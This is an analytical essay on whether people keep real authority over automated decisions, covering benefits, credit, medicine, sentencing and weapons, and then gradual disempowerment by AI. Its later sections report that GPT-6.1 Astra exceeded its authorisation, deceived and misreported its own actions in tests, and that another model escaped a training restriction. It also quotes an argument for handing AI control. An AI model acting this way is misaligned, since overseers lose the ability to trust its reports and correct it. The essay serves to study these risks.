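A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The court found that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

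The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She couldn't get one from the lender either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The SCHUFA case involved separate companies, whereas Nora's agency runs its own software, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to her case. But if Tom and his colleagues refuse nearly every flagged claim, the score plays much the same role as OQ's did. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 supports this, since it states that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An office that refuses, say, 70% of flagged claims is a harder case, because the court did not specify how much reliance is too much.

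If the refusal counts as automated, it is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if Nora never objects. The agency would probably need a law authorising it to decide this way. According to the CJEU, such a law must at least let Nora obtain human intervention, give her side and challenge the decision. Someone would then have to consider her evidence about her sister's payments and be able to change the result.

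To use those rights, Nora needs to know what to dispute. The CJEU considered this in February 2025 in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Like the reasons the loan consultants invented for their bank's refusals, the information she later received didn't match the decision. It suggested that her credit was very good, but the profiling had classed her as not creditworthy.

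The court ruled that people must be able to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they contest it. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. A complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

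This could help Nora even though nobody can see the pattern. The agency could run the software again without her sister's payments. If the score fell from 92% to 15%, Nora would know which payments to explain, although no one could say why they had looked suspicious. But the score might depend on all the payments together, so removing any small group would hardly change it. The ruling doesn't ban systems like that, but an agency that couldn't give Nora a usable explanation would find it hard to comply with the ruling.

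The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person made the decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. So the agency couldn't avoid explaining itself by having Tom sign. The 2026 amendments did not postpone this right, but they postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether Nora could use the right before December 2027.

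The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they inform the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a person's signature alone does not exempt it from the rules.

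EU law prohibits automated refusals unless an exception applies, while British law usually allows them if the safeguards are in place. The difference matters less for Nora than for a borrower, because an EU government can authorise automated benefit decisions by law. In both places, the agency could let software refuse her first and involve a capable person only if she complained. Claimants who didn't understand the refusal, or were too ill to dispute it, might never reach that person.

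### Rules that forbid a machine to refuse alone

California has two laws that require a person's involvement when software is used in certain harmful decisions. The first, SB 1120, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. Insurers use software to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, but under the law the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, must make the determination after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

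SB 1120 also bars the software from basing its output solely on data about groups of patients, and lets regulators inspect it. The law therefore covers the evidence behind a refusal as well as who signs it. An insurer could still give its physicians so many cases that they approved whatever the software proposed, but a physician who never opened the patient's file would be breaking the law.

California's second law, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that he shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools. SB 947 passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

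What the law requires depends on how much an employer relies on the software. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, explains that employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. If they rely on it primarily, they must arrange a human review and give workers notice and access to data. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* adds that the reviewer must "review and corroborate" the decision. Employers may therefore have a reason to claim that the software was only one of several considerations.

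Neither law covers Nora's benefit, but similar rules would change her case. Tom could not refuse her just because the software gave a high score. He would have to look at her circumstances and find something else that supported a refusal. If he found nothing, he would have to pay her or investigate further. If he asked about the payments, he would learn about her sister.

The cost is that some people would receive money they were not entitled to. Suppose the software flags 100 claimants with Nora's score, and 92 of them do have undeclared income. Officers find independent proof for 60 of the 92. Requiring corroboration saves eight people from a wrongful refusal, but the agency also pays 32 people who don't qualify. If these are the only effects, the rule is worth having when a wrongful refusal does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful payment. (The numbers are invented.)

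The rule also depends on what counts as corroboration. If Tom could support a refusal by noting that Nora had submitted a form two days late, the second reason would add nothing. A second program trained on the same bank records might repeat the first one's mistake. Useful corroboration would have to come from a different source, such as an employer's payroll record showing wages that Nora hadn't declared.

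*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar limit for software that helps distribute humanitarian aid. The software may put households in a queue for human review but may not reject any of them. As in the earlier example of scarce flats, households at the back of the queue may still get nothing. Nowak has not yet trained the system on real data.

### Rules that let a machine decide under conditions

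In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a diabetic eye-screening system that was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web. It reads retinal photographs taken in primary care and recommends that patients it clears be screened again in 12 months.

The agency relied on a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system detected the disease in about 87% of patients who had more than a mild form of it, and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it excluded people with warning signs such as persistent loss of vision. Eye specialists can see the disease in photographs, so researchers could check the system against their readings. The system has the final say because most primary care clinics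 don't have such a specialist.

Utah has gone further by letting software renew some prescriptions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. Doctronic's software can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

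Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how an AI system renews prescriptions in Utah. The system confirms the patient's identity and that they are in the state. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and whether the patient has been taking the drug as prescribed. If the software finds a problem, it passes the case to a clinician. Otherwise it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI may not start a new prescription, renew a controlled or addictive drug, or change a treatment plan.

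The latest reports show that the software isn't yet deciding alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot as still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the software's work. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they objected to six or seven renewals for every 100 requests. The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and agreement between a doctor and the software doesn't prove that either was right. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, said there were still doctors in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work", which suggests that the software may have more authority in practice than it has formally.

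The pilot has also raised the question of who may give a machine this power. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the physicians and other clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the programme had blindsided them. Another dispute is over how much information about the patient the software needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the information available to the software with what human prescribers usually know when they renew a drug. A chatbot that relies only on a patient's answers can miss a recent test result that the patient has forgotten or never understood.

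If Nora's agency followed these examples, it would first have to test the software on claims with known answers, then let it decide only the types it had judged well. Officials would decide the others. But IDx-DR refers patients with signs of disease to a specialist, and Doctronic's software passes problems to a clinician, so neither example supports letting software refuse Nora's claim by itself. The closest equivalent would be software that approved straightforward claims by itself and sent Nora's to Tom.

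### Sentencing and weapons

Some rules let a machine influence a serious decision as long as a person exercises judgement somewhere in the process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had referred to COMPAS, a program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the facts about him.

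The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it unfairly rates minority offenders as high-risk.

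These limits are hard to enforce because other people can't see how much the score influenced the judge. A judge who would have chosen four years might choose six after seeing the score, then sincerely attribute the sentence to the seriousness of the crime. The warnings also give no guidance on how much to discount the score. Under the same rule, Tom could use the score as long as he gave another reason for refusing Nora, but he might find that reason convincing because of the score.

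The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon and what it may attack. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use.

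This makes sense for a ship under missile attack, when nobody has time to consider each missile. It gives people control over the general policy, but may leave them with none over an individual strike. Under a similar rule, the head of Nora's agency could decide that the software should handle all claims of a certain type, and nobody would have to look at hers. The arrangement is much harder to defend in a benefits office, which has time to look at each claim.

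### Which rules reach real authority?

A person has real authority over Nora's claim only if they can learn something that bears on it and then change the result. Most of the rules guarantee the second part more clearly than the first:

| Rule applied to Nora | Who must be able to do what | Kind of authority it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Tom can disregard the score | Mainly formal, unless he also has time and other evidence |
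| GDPR, Article 22 | Nora can give her side to someone who can change the decision | Real, if she gets a usable explanation |
| United Kingdom's 2025 Act | Nora can do the same after a machine has refused her | Real, but only for people who challenge |
| California's approach | Tom must have grounds for refusal besides the score | Real, if the grounds are independent |
| Conditional permission | The regulator sets the limits, and Tom decides the cases outside them | Real for the machine within those limits |
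| *Loomis* | Tom must give another reason for refusing | Mainly formal |
| Weapons directive | Senior officials decide where to use the system | Real over policy, but not over Nora's claim |

The SCHUFA ruling goes furthest beyond formal authority, because it considers what lenders do with a score rather than who claims to have made the decision. A regulator could apply the same test to Nora's agency by counting how many flagged claims its officers approve. A very low number wouldn't prove that officers were deferring to the software, since the software might usually be right. To find out, the regulator could give them some wrongly flagged claims that contained evidence of the mistake. If they refused those too, their power to override the software would be only formal.

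None of these rules gives Nora or Tom a say in the score at which the software flags a claim. If the agency lowered that threshold from 90% to 70%, many more people would have to explain their bank statements.

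## Can authority given to machines be taken back?

A government can repeal the law that lets software decide benefit claims, and a hospital can cancel its contract with a software supplier. Both have the legal power to withdraw the machine's authority, but using it is practical only if people can still do the work, someone can tell when the machine is failing, and the institution can afford an alternative. These conditions can stop being met even if no rule changes.

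Suppose a benefits agency like Nora's receives 20,000 claims a month. It once had 200 officers who each decided 100 claims a month, but it kept only 40 after software took over. A court then orders it to stop using the software. The officers can decide 4,000 claims a month, so the queue grows by 16,000 every month until new officers are ready. If hiring and training them takes a year, 192,000 people will be waiting by then. A minister who sees this coming will probably ask the court for more time, and the software will keep deciding claims. (The numbers are invented.)

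*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that institutions last only if they preserve people's ability to understand, repair and govern their systems. The colonoscopy studies left it unclear how much skill doctors lose by working with AI, but an agency that dismisses its officers loses all of their skill. Even the automatic return to human reading in Vara's breast screening system works only if radiologists have time to read the exams.

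Failure may also be hard to notice if the agency sees only the software's decisions. The agency could have officers decide a random 2% of claims without seeing the software's output. That would take four officers, give the agency decisions to compare with the software's, and keep some people in practice.

People can't take back the work of detecting a pattern they cannot perceive. A hospital that switched off its software for finding weak hearts from electrocardiograms would have to buy another system, give many more patients ultrasound scans, or accept finding fewer weak hearts. To keep these options, it needs people who can test and replace such systems.

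A choice can also become harder to reverse because others have built around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of Britain's railways. Parliament dealt with their competing track widths in the Gauge Act of 1846. It could have chosen a different width later, but every new mile of track made that more expensive. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it politically, which would make it even harder to withdraw.

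Legal powers can survive long after anyone could realistically use them. The British monarch may still refuse to approve a new law, but none has done so since 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar possible future in which people keep formal authority over AI systems but lose effective influence. It treats the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore that influence.

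### How sensible delegations could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many small decisions that each seem reasonable could leave humanity unable to take authority back from AI systems, even if no system seeks power.

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of the economy's output goes to paying workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some people content.

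AI could remove this dependence, and people's deliberate influence would then weaken too. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages can't put much pressure on companies by shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that get most of their revenue from oil, whose governments need less from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

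Competition makes it hard for any organization to keep decisions with people. Suppose one bank has an officer consider every loan for two days, while another lets software decide in seconds. If the software is about as accurate as the officer, the slower bank will lose customers until it copies its rival or closes. People can lose control of lending this way even if nobody at either bank wants them to.

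AI may also become better at pursuing goals that already harm people. For example, a company that earns money by keeping people on its app could use AI to make the app more addictive. It could then spend the profits on lobbying against regulation, and an economic problem would spread to politics.

Governments may not be able to protect people from this. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on the state for money while the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and in the worst case might struggle to meet basic needs.

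*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions treat human deliberation as a delay to avoid and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to challenge those decisions, which makes the delegation irreversible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, institutions could drift away from what people want even though people still appear to be doing the work.

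The argument is mostly about incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. Oil states are good evidence that governments can neglect citizens they don't need, but Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, so governments don't always follow that incentive.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, objects that people will still own the machines. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners, who can have AI invest it for them. This could make a few people extremely powerful, which is different from everyone losing power. The author doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would give up control if truthful AI advisers warned them what was coming. The author guesses that everyone losing power to AI that does what people want is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme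 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but most people still couldn't take authority back from machines that a small elite owned. The owners may also be less secure than the essay suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

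The essay also argues that gradual change would give people time to understand the problem and respond with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the change could damage people's means of responding. They also warn that the more a safeguard costs, the more people will try to get around it. A country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind countries that didn't, so they think such limits would mostly delay the problem.

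Jedlička thinks these scenarios portray people as too passive. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike over AI. Countries also have different laws and politics, so they are unlikely to hand over authority at the same speed. A country that moved slowly could show others that an alternative works. However, Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

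*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Those powers would be enough to change an agency that had kept its officers, but they would be much less useful if switching off the software meant that nobody received benefits for months.

Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that institutions can unintentionally lose the practical ability to take back authority they have delegated. They have not shown that this will happen everywhere, or that people would fail to rebuild the ability once they noticed it was gone.

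### When AI leads AI research

AI companies are already handing over some of the work of building AI to AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company noted that its own models produced these ratings. The low February figure is somewhat reassuring, because models that routinely overstated Claude's role would probably have reported a higher share even then. But the ratings could become less accurate as people and Claude share more of the work, so someone else should check a sample of them.

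OpenAI said the same month that people still set its research priorities. This resembles one of three futures that Anthropic described earlier in the year, according to The Decoder. In that future, AI makes research far more productive while people keep choosing its direction. In one of the others, progress stalls, and in the other, AI systems improve themselves without needing people. Anthropic thought a stall unlikely and believed it was on the path where people stay in control.

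Staying in control takes time, and human code review has become the main bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company could go faster by reviewing less or by having another AI system review the code, but its researchers would then know less about what they had built.

People may also be losing their advantage in choosing what to do next. gentic.news, a site that summarises AI news, reports that in research sessions Anthropic's best model chose a better next step than the person did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The site still lists choosing which problem to work on, a larger decision, as a human strength.

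Even if people are better at choosing problems, they need evidence to choose well, and much of it may come from the AI system. For example, a research director might have to choose between two methods for finding faults in code. The AI system tests both and reports that method A finds 60% of faults and method B 50%. In fact, A finds only 45%. The director has the final say and chooses sensibly given the report, but the system's error leads her to pick the worse method.

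Her staff could have planted faults and tested method A on them. With about 85 planted faults, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of exposing an error that large. This is a modest amount of work, but she would need staff who could run the test without the system. They would also have to suspect this result out of the hundreds the system had produced.

Control over priorities is useful even without independent evidence. The director can refuse to pursue research she considers dangerous, however promising it looks, and she can stop a project without proving that its results are wrong. But she can't steer research towards a goal without a reliable way to tell whether the research is making progress.

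Anthropic's researchers could probably still take back the work that Claude leads, since people led nearly all of it in February. That will become harder if experienced researchers leave and new ones never learn to run a project without Claude. A company that took work back from AI while its rivals did not would also risk falling behind them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism for slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI. Such a mechanism could reduce that risk, because rivals would have to slow down or pause too.

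### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorisation in tests without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

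Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. It had become more persistent on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. The two are hard to separate, because a system that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may also keep trying when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction.

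Oversight is especially harmed when an AI system misreports its own actions. A user who learns that a system deleted the wrong files can restore them and limit its access. But if the system reports that it deleted nothing, the user has no reason to check, and the system's record seems better than it is. The news reports don't include how often GPT-6.1 Astra did such things, so it is hard to judge how far it fell short.

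Even after people notice a problem, stopping a system can take time. Mint reports that on 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got around a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

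Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no new release date. The company could do this fairly easily because no customers depended on the model yet. Withdrawing a model would be much harder after thousands of businesses had reorganised their work around it.

### Should people keep the final say for good?

Some people think humans should always have the final say. A declaration from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, calls human control "non-negotiable". In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) would let AI handle routine work such as data entry on its own, but they want a person to make the final decision in high-risk work such as robotic surgery.

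People can keep the final say over every decision only if human review improves the results or is worth having even when it makes them worse. They also need enough time to review each case, and institutions that insist on review have to survive competition from those that don't. These conditions often fail. Most bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it did, and reviewers can check little when they can't perceive the pattern. But the case for having people decide is much stronger when a decision is rare, allows time for thought and can't be undone, such as whether to start a war.

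Others think machines should gain authority as their record warrants it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, that an AI system that truly served their interests could govern much better, and that refusing to hand it control "could be a grave mistake". If such a system could prevent thousands of deaths a year, people would die each year that others insisted on human approval of its decisions.

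This view holds only if a system's record predicts how it will behave with more power and in new situations. Someone other than the system must keep the record, and people must agree on what counts as a good result. Authority must also be easy to take back if the record gets worse. A record should not automatically carry over from one version to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more deceptive in tests than the older version.

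Even a perfect record can leave considerable risk. A system that completes 1,000 tasks without exceeding its authority could still exceed it in up to about 3 of every 1,000 tasks. A company that gave it 100,000 tasks a month might face 300 violations a month. That may be tolerable if each one is small and easy to reverse, but not if a single violation could do permanent damage.

A third view is that machines may make many decisions, but people should keep the final say over goals and delegation. One of the Asilomar principles, AI guidelines published in 2017, states that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI in pursuit of goals they have chosen. Conn (2017) points out in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* that most of us let Google Maps choose a route but may not be ready to let a car choose the destination. The Future of Life Institute's declaration repeats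 the Asilomar wording about delegation, so it may be closer to this view than "non-negotiable" suggests.

People often discover what they want only when they see what a goal requires. A health service might tell an AI system to save as many lives as its budget allows, then find that this means closing a small hospital that a remote town depends on. People therefore need to be able to change a goal after seeing its effects, and they need evidence about those effects that doesn't come only from the system. They also need to agree on who may set the goal, since the town and the health service may want different things.

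Keeping the ability to take authority back costs money too. Suppose the benefits agency could keep 60 extra officers in reserve for 3 million a year, and that they would prevent hardship valued at 100 million if the agency had to switch off the software. If the chance of needing the reserve in any year is 5%, it is worth 5 million a year, so the agency should pay for it. If the chance is 1%, it is worth only 1 million. After ten years without trouble, a finance ministry will be tempted to assume the lower chance and cut the reserve. The agency would still have the legal power to switch off the software, but doing so would then cause the hardship that the reserve was meant to prevent.

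People who would give authority to whoever has the better track record and those who want people to keep control of goals could agree about most uses of AI today. They would disagree if a system proved better than people at deciding when people should intervene. Some would let the system make that decision too. Others would refuse, because people might have no way to take the power back if the system later turned out to be wrong. A hospital can try diagnostic software for a year and stop using it if the results are poor, but people can't safely test giving up the power to stop a system.
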